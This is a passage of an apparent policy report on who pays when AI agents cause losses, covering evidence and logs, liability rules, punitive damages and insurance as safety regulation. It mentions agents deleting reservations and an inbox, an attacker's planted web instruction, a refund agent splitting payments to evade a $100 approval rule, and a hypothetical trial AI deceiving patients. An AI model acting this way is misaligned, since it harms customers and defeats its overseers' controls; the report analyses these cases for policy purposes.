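These results suggest that the instructions caused the mistake. The scaffolding and the list made little difference, and another provider's model made the same mistake about as often. But blocking the deletions would also have prevented the loss, so the permissions were a cause as well. If the developer wrote the instructions and the booking company set the permissions, both contributed to the loss. Zhu recommends that policies specify in advance how to divide losses with mixed causes.

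An investigation should also cover the people involved. Trout and colleagues would ask whether the deployer ignored warnings from earlier tests or used the agent for work it was not designed for, and whether anyone was able to step in. Air accident investigators routinely study such decisions. Researchers can also examine a model's internal processing, but Trout and colleagues do not expect this to be practical for claims soon, because the methods are immature and model providers would have to give outsiders extensive access to trade secrets. Few claims will be large enough to justify even the reruns.

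### Why the proof may fail

If an investigator reruns an agent and can't reproduce the mistake that led to a loss, the model may still have caused it. A language model's answers vary, so the agent may make that mistake only once in 1,000 attempts. At that rate, 200 reruns would fail to reproduce it 82% of the time, and the investigator would need about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

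Rerunning an agent is also difficult because each step depends on what the tools returned. An investigator can replay the saved results only while the agent makes the same requests as before. Once it makes a different request, the investigator needs a working copy of the booking system as it was that day.

Outside material may have disappeared too. Trout and colleagues note that an attacker's instruction may have been on a web page that has since changed and that the policyholder does not control. Saving a copy of everything the agent read, rather than just a link, would solve this. The model may also have been retired. The provider may keep a copy, but customers can no longer run it, and its successor may behave differently.

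A deployer can lose evidence by cancelling its contract after an incident, so it should save its records first. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days of termination unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. Clifford Chance says that older technology contracts give customers few rights to oversee a supplier's system or obtain explanations of what it did.

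Li describes a case in which an OpenClaw agent escalated its user's dispute with an insurance company, which then reopened an investigation. Li writes that it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why, both in this case and after the deletion of Summer Yue's inbox.

Insurers can limit cover where evidence is likely to be weak. Xu and colleagues suggest ordinary cover for actions that are easy to verify, such as a change to a database. For claims over a model's output, where proof is often partial, they suggest lower limits and requiring the customer to bear a share of the loss.

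### What missing logs decide

US courts generally require an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. The insurer also has to prove its case when it sues a supplier. If nobody kept logs, it may therefore lose both disputes over the same deletion:

| What the evidence shows | Policy excludes failures of upstream models | Policy has no such exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model caused the loss | Insurer pays nothing; the booking company bears $2 million, less any recovery up to $50,000 | Insurer pays $1,975,000 and may recover up to $50,000 |
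| The booking company's instructions caused it | Insurer pays $1,975,000 and recovers nothing | Insurer pays $1,975,000 and recovers nothing |
| Nobody can tell, because there are no logs | Insurer pays $1,975,000 and recovers nothing | Insurer pays $1,975,000 and recovers nothing |

Trout and colleagues conclude that insurers effectively cannot enforce an upstream exclusion unless they require the necessary records, including the model version, tool calls, inputs and outputs, and data sources.

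The exclusion also gives the booking company a reason not to keep logs, since logs that prove the model was at fault would cost it almost $2 million. An insurer can counter this by making log-keeping a condition of cover, so that a company without logs risks losing its whole claim. Removing the exclusion would also weaken the incentive, because evidence against the model would then cost the company much less.

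### The incentive not to investigate

Records can also hurt their owner in a lawsuit. If the booking company's logs show that the agent had wrongly deleted reservations three times before, the hotels can argue that the company knew about the danger and did nothing. US courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but that power does little about a company that never kept the records.

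Trout and colleagues report that firms and insurers trying to limit liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and that firms bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They say there is evidence of this in cyber insurance. Firms have reason to fear that such findings will be used against them. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give an outside firm's report on its data breach to customers who were suing it.

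Good records can protect a company, for instance by proving that it tested the agent and fixed earlier faults. Under the EU's new product liability rules, withholding evidence can count against a developer. A careful company gains more from its logs than a careless one, but neither can be sure before an accident what the logs will show.

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim and arrange in advance for AI specialists to investigate. They also propose that governments require disclosure of severe incidents and run an anonymous, voluntary reporting system like NASA's for aviation. Governments could also change the rules on what companies must hand over in lawsuits, so that an honest investigation does not put a company at a disadvantage.

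The forensic report is the easiest of these to introduce, because an insurer can require it in its policies without a new law. But it is written after the loss, so it can't replace logs that nobody kept. Injured parties may also demand a copy. Anonymous reports would help insurers estimate how often agents fail, but they wouldn't help decide who pays for a particular failure.

Legal protection for investigations would encourage candour, but it could deprive injured people of the evidence they need. US aviation law compromises by letting claimants in a damages lawsuit use the National Transportation Safety Board's factual findings about an accident, but not its conclusions. A similar rule for AI agents could protect a company's analysis of a failure while giving the people harmed access to the logs. Courts would still have to decide how to treat reruns, which are experiments carried out after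 the loss but may be the best evidence of its cause.

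## Proposals for dividing liability among developers, deployers and users

Under standard contracts, a developer whose agent causes a $2 million loss may owe its customer only $50,000. Whether the law should allow that depends partly on who could have prevented the loss. Besides compensating injured people, liability gives whoever expects to pay a reason to take precautions.

### The cheapest-precaution test

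*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the economics of accident law to AI agents and argues that liability should fall on the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties can reduce the harm, exempting one of them gives that party too little reason to invest in safety.

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss to a stranger. The developer can fix a weakness for $5,000 and cut the risk by 40%. The deployer can limit the agent's permissions for $8,000 and cut it by 60%. The user can review every action, which takes $45,000 worth of time and cuts the risk by 80%. Each percentage applies to the risk left by the other precautions.

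| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Developer's fix | $5,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Deployer's limit | $8,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 |
| User's review | $45,000 | $10,000 | $55,000 |
| Fix and limit | $13,000 | $12,000 | $25,000 |
| All three | $58,000 | $2,400 | $60,400 |

The user's review prevents the most harm but costs more than it saves. The deployer's limit is the best single precaution, and adding the developer's fix saves another $3,000, so the law should aim for both the limit and the fix.

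Splitting every loss in fixed shares would not lead the companies to take both precautions. Once the limit is in place, the fix prevents $8,000 of expected losses, so the developer will spend $5,000 on it only if it bears at least 62.5% of each loss. Once the fix is in place, the limit prevents $18,000 of expected losses, so the deployer will spend $8,000 on it only if it bears at least 44.4% of each loss. Those shares add up to more than 100%. To get both precautions, either the law must make who pays depend on who was careless, or the two companies must reach an agreement with each other.

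### Negligence for each party

Under a negligence rule, a party pays only if it skipped a reasonable precaution. If every lapse could be proved in court, the developer would make the fix, the deployer would set the limit, and nobody would have to do the wasteful review. Senate negotiators favour a version of this rule. Their draft bill includes a duty of care for AI firms and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

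Negligence is hard to prove. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that a claimant must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that US courts do not count "don't deploy the system" as such a step.

Even when a lapse is known, a claim against the developer may fail, because US civil courts usually require proof that the carelessness more likely than not caused the loss. The developer's fix would have prevented only 40% of losses. Unless the trace shows that the fix would have prevented the particular loss, every claim fails, and the developer has no legal reason to spend the $5,000 on it.

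Under a negligence rule, third parties also bear the remaining $12,000 a year in harm. A careful company pays them nothing, even if it runs ten such agents instead of one and exposes them to ten times as much harm.

### Strict liability for deployers

Under strict liability, a party pays for harm even if it was careful. The best argument for holding deployers strictly liable is that they decide what an agent may do and an injured person can usually find them. Employers are already liable for their employees' careless mistakes. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, suggest that the same standard for agents might discourage layoffs, because companies could no longer escape liability by blaming the software's autonomy.

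But deployers often cannot fix the fault that caused the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes them as often smaller and less technically capable than developers, although they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs. In the example, the deployer would set its limit, the developer would do nothing, and the total cost would be $28,000.

### Strict liability for developers

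Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, where the law imposes strict liability, making people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Developers know most about how their models fail, and one repair can protect every customer. A fix that costs $500,000 to build comes to $5,000 per deployer if 100 deployers use the agent, and $50 if 10,000 do. Strict liability also spares the injured person from explaining what went wrong inside a model.

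Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

A developer, however, does not know how each customer will use its model. If the developer alone pays, the deployer has no reason to limit permissions, and the total in the example rises to $35,000.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, raises an insurance objection to strict liability. Many injured people already have health insurance, and product prices include the cost of the seller's liability cover for the same injuries. Strict liability would greatly expand this double cover, which customers pay for. If the extra cover costs them more than the added safety is worth, strict liability leaves potential victims worse off. The objection is strongest for bodily injury.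 Few people insure themselves against an agent sending their savings to a stranger, so liability cover for that loss would duplicate little existing insurance.

### Joint liability with later contribution

Joint and several liability, which the EU's new product liability rules already use, lets an injured person collect the full amount from any responsible party. That party can then claim contributions from the others according to their fault. The companies that hold the evidence therefore argue among themselves about models, permissions and logs. This arrangement can also lead the companies in the example to take both precautions, because a developer that skipped the fix would have to contribute.

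Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 US participants to each read two stories about accidental harm from generative AI and divide the fault as jurors would. The participants first divided it among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, then divided it again after learning that the system could not legally bear fault.

About 36% blamed the system in at least one story. In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the system, some of its share later moved to the victim or the user. Much of this was rescaling, in which everyone else's share grew in proportion. In 26 of the 95 answers the researchers could check, the victim or the user gained more than rescaling would explain.

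If blame shifts to a user who has no money, the victim can go unpaid. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for deployers and users who fail to take reasonable care. This would not help when blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 answers.

They also tested whether jurors who know about such a rule invent fault to trigger it. For joint and several liability, the estimated effect was 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to 7.5). This interval rules out a large effect in these stories, but the participants answered online, without lawyers or other jurors.

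The rule can be harsh on a solvent company that did little wrong. If a developer is 10% at fault for a $1 million loss and the deployer is 90% at fault but bankrupt, the developer pays the full $1 million and cannot recover the deployer's $900,000 share. To price the developer's policy, an insurer would have to assess every deployer's finances as well as the quality of the product. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the cost could slow innovation at smaller firms.

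### Exclusive liability for one party

Exclusive liability sends all victims' claims to one designated party and protects everyone else in the supply chain from being sued. Nuclear law places this liability on the plant's operator. Trout would place it on the developers of the most advanced models, but only for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would be strictly liable up to a cap.

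The proposal's main strength is that it makes a disaster easier to insure. Without it, insurers may have to reserve money for the same event under policies held by the model provider, the application developer and a thousand deployers. With one liable party, they can commit that money to one policy, and the cap lets them know the most they could owe. The cap need not weaken the incentive to be careful, because no company can pay more than it has and Trout would set the cap well above that amount. Trout argues that raising it far beyond $200 billion would mainly make developers do less rather than take more care.

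The nuclear comparison supports making one party exclusively liable more than it supports choosing the developer as that party. A plant operator controls the reactor every day, which makes it more like a deployer. Trout cites studies that usually find that developers can take precautions at the lowest cost and that deployers have less influence as models become more autonomous. But a payment limit that the bank enforces also works on a highly autonomous agent. Trout and colleagues note that the designated party can usually still seek money from others after paying. This would restore some of the deployer's incentive to take precautions, but it would also bring back some of the litigation.

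### Protection for independently verified products

Another proposal would reward developers for passing an outside inspection. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends that governments license independent verifiers. It also favours a federal framework modelled on the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits the liability of companies selling approved anti-terrorism technology. Unlike a jury, a verifier can inspect logs and safeguards before an accident. Developers would know what the law requires, and insurers could have more information about the risk.

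The case for protecting certified developers from liability depends on how good the inspection is. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that it is hard to predict how people will use a system. Full immunity would also remove the legal incentive to do more than the standard requires. If a new attack appears a month after certification, and a $1,000 patch would prevent $10,000 of expected losses, an immune developer has no legal reason to release it.

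Trout and colleagues favour standards but warn against giving developers blanket immunity in exchange for certification. Courts could instead presume that a certified developer was careful unless the injured person proves otherwise. Because the developer could still be held liable, it would have a reason to keep releasing patches.

### When contracts can correct a poor rule

Companies can sometimes negotiate the right precautions even if the law puts liability on the wrong company. If only the deployer is liable in the example, the developer's fix is worth $8,000 to the deployer and costs the developer $5,000, so both gain if the deployer pays $6,000 for it. If only the developer is liable, it can offer a discount to deployers that limit the agent's permissions.

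Nguyen and colleagues leave the division between developer and deployer to contracts for this reason. That is sensible for a bank negotiating with a model provider, but a small shop lacks the bargaining power and cannot check whether a promised fix works. Hopkins and Klyman (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, treat differences in power along the supply chain as one of the factors that affect which remedies people get and how likely they are to get them. CSIS adds that when vendors cap their liability, deployers pass the losses they are left with on to consumers.

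Strangers whom an agent might injure take no part in negotiations between the developer and deployer. If the law gives them no claim, the developer and deployer have nothing to bargain about, because neither will pay for precautions that save only strangers money. In the example, neither would buy the $13,000 of precautions that would prevent $38,000 of expected harm.

### Firms too poor to pay

Contracts also fail when the liable company cannot pay. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one, since that is all they can lose.

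Suppose the deployer in the example has $100,000 in assets and is strictly liable. Its expected loss is 5% of $100,000, or $5,000. The permission limit would reduce that loss by $3,000 but cost $8,000, so the deployer doesn't buy it. It would need about $267,000 in assets before the limit was worth buying.

Negligence does better here because a deployer that sets the limit escapes liability altogether, so the limit is worth buying once the company has $160,000. Shavell assumed that precautions cost effort, and *On the Judgment Proof Problem* shows that the comparison can reverse when they cost money instead. With a single all-or-nothing precaution like this one, however, counting the cost as money barely changes either figure.

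Poor companies also have little reason to insure. Full cover for the $1 million loss would cost this deployer at least $50,000 a year, and nine-tenths of that would go towards losses it could not pay itself. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) considers requiring companies to hold assets or insurance, but warns that this can shut out some whose work is worthwhile.

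A rich developer could use a contract to shift all the liability to a deployer with few assets, which would leave victims unpaid and give neither company much reason to be careful. Even the largest developers can pay only so much. According to CSIS, OpenAI's insurance is reportedly capped at about $300 million, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. Trout and colleagues discuss making the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer cannot, much as members of a mutual insurer would.

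### Punitive damages for uninsurable catastrophes

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and the worst might leave nobody to sue. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, when smaller accidents reveal the same danger. Courts would add punitive damages to the victims' compensation. US law normally reserves these damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition Weil would remove.

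*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some, who fall ill and sue. Each patient's punitive damages would be:

punitive damages = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

- *N* is the expected uninsurable harm, judged from what the company should have known when it trained or deployed the system.
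- *C*ₚ is the patient's ordinary compensation, and *C*ₜ is the total expected harm for which victims could collect compensation.
- *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against this patient's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk, and *E*ₐ is the average for all such injuries. If halving the expected injury also halves the uninsurable risk, the value is 1. If it reduces that risk by only 10%, the value is 0.2.

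If the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, *N* would be $1 billion. A patient who suffered $1 million of the $50 million in compensable harm would receive $20 million in punitive damages if the two *E* values are equal. A company that prevented half the injuries without reducing the catastrophic risk would still owe $1 billion in punitive damages, divided among fewer patients, because only measures that make catastrophe less likely would lower that total.

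The amount the company owes also depends on how courts calculate *C*ₜ. Suppose there was a 25% chance that the system would injure anyone in this way. If courts use the actual harm of $50 million, the company pays $1 billion a quarter of the time, or $250 million on average. To charge $1 billion on average, courts would have to use the expected harm of $12.5 million, which raises the amount owed to $4 billion whenever a case arises. The formula calls for expected harm, but Weil advises estimating it from the harm actually done.

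Weil accepts that the method works poorly if catastrophes come without smaller accidents first, and that companies might learn to prevent the smaller accidents without removing the larger danger. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) adds that the damages may be unconstitutional, that courts' estimates would vary widely, and that companies might prefer to spend on lawyers. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil calls estimating an unrealised catastrophe a formidable challenge but replies that the problem is not unique to liability. Trout's alternative, a government indemnity with fees based on risk, needs the same estimate, which he would get by surveying experts.

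For insurers, the proposal turns a $50 million claim into one of more than $1 billion. If two juries' estimates of *N* differ by a factor of 100, the same accident could add $10 million or $1 billion. Some US states also forbid insurance for punitive damages. Trout and colleagues say that limiting or barring such damages would make liability easier to insure, but they note that Weil, who contributed to their paper, wants to expand them. Insurers need a predictable maximum, but any maximum they could afford would leave most of the cost of a catastrophe out of the developer's calculations.

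### Consumers, professionals and malicious users

Consumers can see a chat window but not the agent's permissions or logs. In the example, once the two companies have acted, the user's $45,000 review would prevent only $9,600 of expected losses. Making consumers liable for skipping this review would not persuade them to do it, but the law can reasonably require them to read a confirmation screen.

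Professionals can often check an agent's work more cheaply because they know the subject. If an accountant's review cost $4,000 and was just as effective, adding it to the fix and the limit would reduce the total cost from $25,000 to $19,400. But the last person to approve an action should not pay for every hidden fault that led to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* criticises current rules for exposing that supervisor to liability while sparing the designer of the memory or search component that caused the error. A fairer rule would make professionals liable for mistakes that a competent review would have caught.

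Malicious users cause harm deliberately, so they should pay for all of it. But victims may never find them, or may find that they have no money, and liability insurance normally excludes deliberate harm. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for misuse. The cheapest-precaution test supports holding a developer liable if it skipped a safeguard worth its cost, but holding developers liable for all misuse would make them pay for crimes they could not have prevented.

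### The facts that decide the choice

Changing one number can change which rule is best. If the developer's fix cut the risk by less than 25%, it would not be worth adding to the deployer's limit, and strict liability for deployers alone would cost the least. If the deployer's limit cut the risk by less than about 27%, strict liability for developers alone would cost the least. Nobody has published the claims data needed to measure either effect for business agents.

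| Fact to establish | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Can traces show which precaution would have prevented the loss? | Negligence can work | Strict liability, or a presumption of fault |
| Can the deployer pay for the harm it causes? | Deployer liability can work | Joint or developer liability |
| Can deployers verify and pay for a developer's fix? | Contracts can correct a poor rule | The law should give the developer its own exposure |
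| Do likely victims already have their own insurance? | Strict liability duplicates more cover | Strict liability fills more of a gap |
| Do inspections predict losses? | Some protection for verified products | No protection beyond use as evidence |
| Do smaller accidents usually come before a catastrophe? | Punitive damages could deter it | Controls must come before deployment |

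## Whether insurance makes AI agents safer

A company that is legally liable for an AI agent's mistakes will probably buy insurance, and its insurer will then also want fewer mistakes. But insurance also gives the company less reason to be careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to reduce harm outweigh moral hazard.

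The careful shop has a $100 approval rule and an expected loss of $400 a year, while the careless shop has no rule and an expected loss of $1,600. If the careful shop drops its rule after buying insurance and the insurer makes it bring the rule back, the insurer has only undone a change that the insurance caused. If the insurer makes the careless shop adopt the rule, the shop's expected loss is $1,200 a year lower than it would be without insurance.

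Trout therefore expects insurers to help most where firms already take too little care. He puts the developers of the most advanced models in that group, because they are racing for market share, could not pay for the largest disasters, and lose much of the benefit of their safety research to competitors.

### What insurers would have to do

| What the insurer does | At the shop | What this needs |
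|---|---|---|
| Inspects | Tests whether the agent pays when a customer invents a manager's approval | Staff who can test agents, and customers who will let them |
| Sets conditions | Requires approval of refunds above $100 | Knowledge of which safeguards work, and a way to check that they stay on |
| Charges careless firms more | Raises the premium if the shop drops its rule | A saving on the premium that exceeds the cost of the precaution |
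| Learns from claims | Finds that most wrong refunds followed invented approvals, and changes its conditions | Honest, detailed records of enough similar claims |

After selling a policy, an insurer has a reason to prevent claims because it keeps the money it would have paid out. It may also gain from precautions that no single customer would pay for. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours, whom the same insurer may cover. Similarly, an insurer with 1,000 customers using the same agent could pay for a fix that is worth only a few dollars to each of them. The insurer has these incentives only if people can sue its customers, and according to a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, insurance probably won't work without liability.

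### The anesthesia Closed Claims Project

Supporters' most detailed example comes from medicine. In the early 1980s, anesthesiologists were about 3% of insured US doctors but accounted for 11% of what insurers paid for injuries to patients. The American Society of Anesthesiologists and the University of Washington started the Closed Claims Project in 1984 to find out what was going wrong. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner 2001) describes the method. Insurers open their files on closed malpractice claims, volunteer anesthesiologists write a standard summary of each one, and the society pays for the work. By 2001 the database held 5,480 claims.

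In *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989), reviewers judged which injuries better monitoring could have prevented. Payments for those injuries were 11 times as large as payments for the others. The reviewers thought that using devices to measure both oxygen in the blood and carbon dioxide in the breath might have prevented 93% of the injuries they judged preventable.

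Insurers also rewarded doctors for using the devices. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) reports discounts of up to 25% in several states for following the society's monitoring standards. In Massachusetts, where the scheme began in 1987, a doctor who followed the standards paid about $13,800 for an occurrence policy in July 1990, compared with a list price of $24,268 two years earlier.

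Patients did become much safer. Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Posner found that the share of claims involving death or a permanent, disabling injury fell from 64% to 41%. The share involving breathing problems, which the monitors detect, fell from 36% to 14%, while the shares for heart problems and faulty equipment hardly changed.

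That pattern is good evidence that the monitors worked, but weaker evidence that insurance was responsible. The doctors' society ran the project and wrote the monitoring standards. Massachusetts insurers were rewarding compliance with those standards two years before the claims study of the monitors appeared. In Colorado, one insurer issued safety guidelines but neither required doctors to follow them nor offered a discount for doing so, and its claims also fell.

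The mix of operations also changed. Outpatient surgery went from almost none of the claims in the 1970s to 25% in the 1990s, and most of those injuries were minor. This change can't fully explain the fall in the share of claims involving severe injury. Even if no outpatient claim had involved a severe injury, 55% of the other claims would have, compared with 64% of all claims in the 1970s.

The closest thing to a comparison group is in Massachusetts. Before the scheme, the state's malpractice insurance pool received six to eight claims a year for injuries from lack of oxygen. In the scheme's first six months the pool received six, none of them against a participating doctor. From January 1988 to February 1990 it received two, when the old rate would have produced 13 to 17. So large a drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but doctors chose whether to join, and Turpin does not report how many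 did. If joining made no difference, the probability that all six early claims would be against doctors who had not joined is 1 in 64 if half had joined, but about 1 in 4 if only a fifth had.

Insurers probably helped spread doctors' good idea faster, but they would have to work much faster for AI agents. A claim took an average of five years to get from the injury to the project's database. Claims that old could still apply to new patients because the human lung had not changed, but a business may replace its agent's model several times in five years. However, an agent's traces can be ready for study the same day.

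### Cyber insurers' loss ratios

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, but most of the evidence is loss ratios. Trout and colleagues report a 74-point gap in 2020 between the best and worst quartiles of large US cyber insurers. The best insurers may have made their customers safer, but they may also have charged more, picked safer customers or been lucky.

An insurer can lower its loss ratio just by raising prices. If it collects $100 million in premiums and pays $72 million in claims, its ratio is 72%. If it then raises premiums by 60% and pays the same claims, the ratio falls to 45% without the insurer preventing any attacks. The US industry's ratio fell sharply from 72% in 2020 as premiums rose. Carrier Management reports that the rating agency Fitch also credited less costly ransomware incidents and a larger share of victims who paid no ransom. Better backups may have contributed to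 those changes, but nobody has shown how much insurers were responsible for them.

Selection can have the same effect. Suppose 500 careful firms each have a 2% chance of a successful attack in a year and 500 careless firms each have a 6% chance, so the expected total is 40 attacks. An insurer that accepts only the careful firms will have a low loss ratio, but the expected total will still be 40. If its refusals lead 200 careless firms to become careful, the total falls to 32. The insurer's accounts are the same in either case unless those 200 firms become customers, and even then its claim rate stays at 2%.

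Later figures show that cyber insurance is usually profitable, but they also don't compare attacks on insured firms with attacks on similar uninsured ones, so they are almost no evidence about safety. Insurance Day's *Cyber 'more profitable than other lines'* describes an international study of cyber insurers in which the median ratio was 33%, compared with 58% for all non-life insurance, though a handful of insurers did far worse. In the US, the ratio rose for a second year in 2025, to 53%, according to Claims Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

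Research on other kinds of insurance better separates selection from prevention. Trout cites a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted then became 30% safer. In the studies of pollution insurance he reviews, cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have prevented accidents.

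### The case against relying on insurers

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that using insurance to improve safety has already failed in cybersecurity. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked experts how to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would discover which defences worked and reward firms for using them. The market grew, but most insurers still set premiums by revenue and industry. A firm that improves its security therefore pays about the same premium as before, which suggests to its managers that the improvement was not worth making.

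One reason is that insurers see little of how a firm actually operates. They rely on long questionnaires, and a firm can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor login while leaving it off for some old accounts. The shop could also truthfully answer that its agent needs approval for refunds above $100, even though the agent can avoid this rule by issuing two refunds of $60.

Competition discourages insurers from checking their clients' safety more thoroughly. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that brokers and clients press cyber insurers to keep their checks light, and that an insurer with demanding checks risks losing customers to its rivals. Rivals can also benefit from an insurer's safety work. Suppose an insurer spends $5,000 helping a shop restrict what its AI agent can do, which reduces expected claims by $3,000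 a year. The insurer needs to keep the shop for two years to recover the $5,000, but after one year a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer shop a lower premium.

An insurer may also save more by spending on legal defence than on prevention. If it expects $100,000 of claims and can reduce them by $40,000 with either $10,000 of legal work or a $25,000 repair to the agent, it will choose the legal work, and the agent will go on harming just as many people. Schwarcz and Wolff add that the lawyers cyber insurers supply after an attack sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. Without that record, the insurer can't work out which safeguards to require.

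Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find AI even harder than cybersecurity. The surge in ransomware took insurers by surprise, and AI systems change at least as quickly as attackers' methods. Experts also agree on few safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks with frequent, visible accidents, such as self-driving cars. For other AI risks, they favour direct regulation, starting with compulsory incident reporting, though they accept that regulators will also struggle to choose the right safeguards.

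Other researchers have found similar problems. In a 2021 study cited by Trout, Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham concluded that new data tools had changed cyber insurers' behavior very little. Talesh had earlier found that insurers covering discrimination claims mostly coached employers on how to avoid lawsuits.

### The supporters' replies

Trout's 2026 article responds directly to Schwarcz and Wolff. He works for AIUC, though he finished the underlying research before he joined. He points out that many cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously rather than relying only on yearly questionnaires, and that insurers have agreed to require some controls, including multi-factor login. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits insurers' worries with helping to make multi-factor login standard.

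The agreement came late, and Trout and colleagues themselves suggest that insurers might have reduced the ransomware surge of 2020 and 2021 if they had insisted on such controls earlier. Scanning is also less useful for agents unless the insurer can see their traces. A scan may find an unpatched server, but it won't reveal that a refund agent splits payments to stay under its limit.

Trout's second reply is that crude pricing still does some good. If the shop's premium depends on the number of refunds its agent handles, the shop has to pay more to expand the agent's work and may decide not to. This is true, but the price discourages safe and unsafe refunds equally, and the shop still saves nothing by keeping its $100 rule.

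He accepts that insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to engineers, and wants legislators to make that less profitable through disclosure rules and liability without proof of fault. He cites workers' compensation as a precedent. In the 1910s, US states made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working methods also improved over those years, so, as with anesthesia, it is unclear how much of the improvement insurers caused, and this example gives even less detail about the causes.

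Both sides support California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which requires large AI companies to report their safeguards. Trout adds that even critics accept that specialised insurers and mutuals can reduce losses. On policies for ordinary business agents, Schwarcz and Wolff have the stronger evidence for now, because insurers can use premiums to reward only the precautions they can observe. Their case would be considerably weaker if insurers had wider access to agents' traces.

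### Making insurance compulsory

Deployers with few assets have little reason to buy liability insurance unless a law requires it. Suppose an agent's expected loss is $50,000 a year, and a permission limit costing $8,000 would cut it by 60%. If the deployer must buy full cover and the insurer can check the limit, setting it should save at least $30,000 in premiums, so even a firm with $100,000 in assets will set it. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, so the firm won't spend the $8,000. The insurer pays the victim in both cases, but the agent is safer only when the insurer can check the limit.

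A law requiring insurance for AI agents would do better to put the duty on companies according to what their agents can do, such as move customers' money or change medical records, than to require cover for each agent. Car insurance is the obvious model, but every car has a registration number, whereas an AI agent has none and a business can start 100 copies of one in an afternoon. Car insurers also have claims data from millions of similar drivers, minimum limits are low (California requires $30,000 for one person's injuries), and US states have schemes that find cover for drivers whom no insurer wants. Requiring insurance could also make companies less careful, since a study of traffic deaths that Trout cites found strong evidence that being insured had this effect on drivers.

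Trout compares two possible laws for AI:

| | Broad law | Narrow law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many harms, including small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including a subsidiary of the company | Only an independent insurer with a high financial rating |
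| Likely result | Insurers compete on price and wait for claims data | One specialist insurer studies the risk closely |

He prefers the narrow law because an insurer with billions of dollars at stake can't wait for claims data. He would bar subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, since they are not independent enough to restrain the parent.

The narrow law would not affect the refund agent. A broad law could, but the minimum limits it required would have to rise with the damage an agent could do, because small companies would struggle to afford a single high minimum. Trout puts typical technology E&O premiums at 0.3% to 3% of the policy limit, so $100 million of cover would cost a small company between $300,000 and $3 million a year.

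Requiring insurance that nobody can buy would effectively ban the activity it covers. CSIS observes that many American businesses already treat an activity they can't insure as prohibited. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to sell catastrophe cover up to a few hundred million dollars, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit, but he expects the market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year if it were available.

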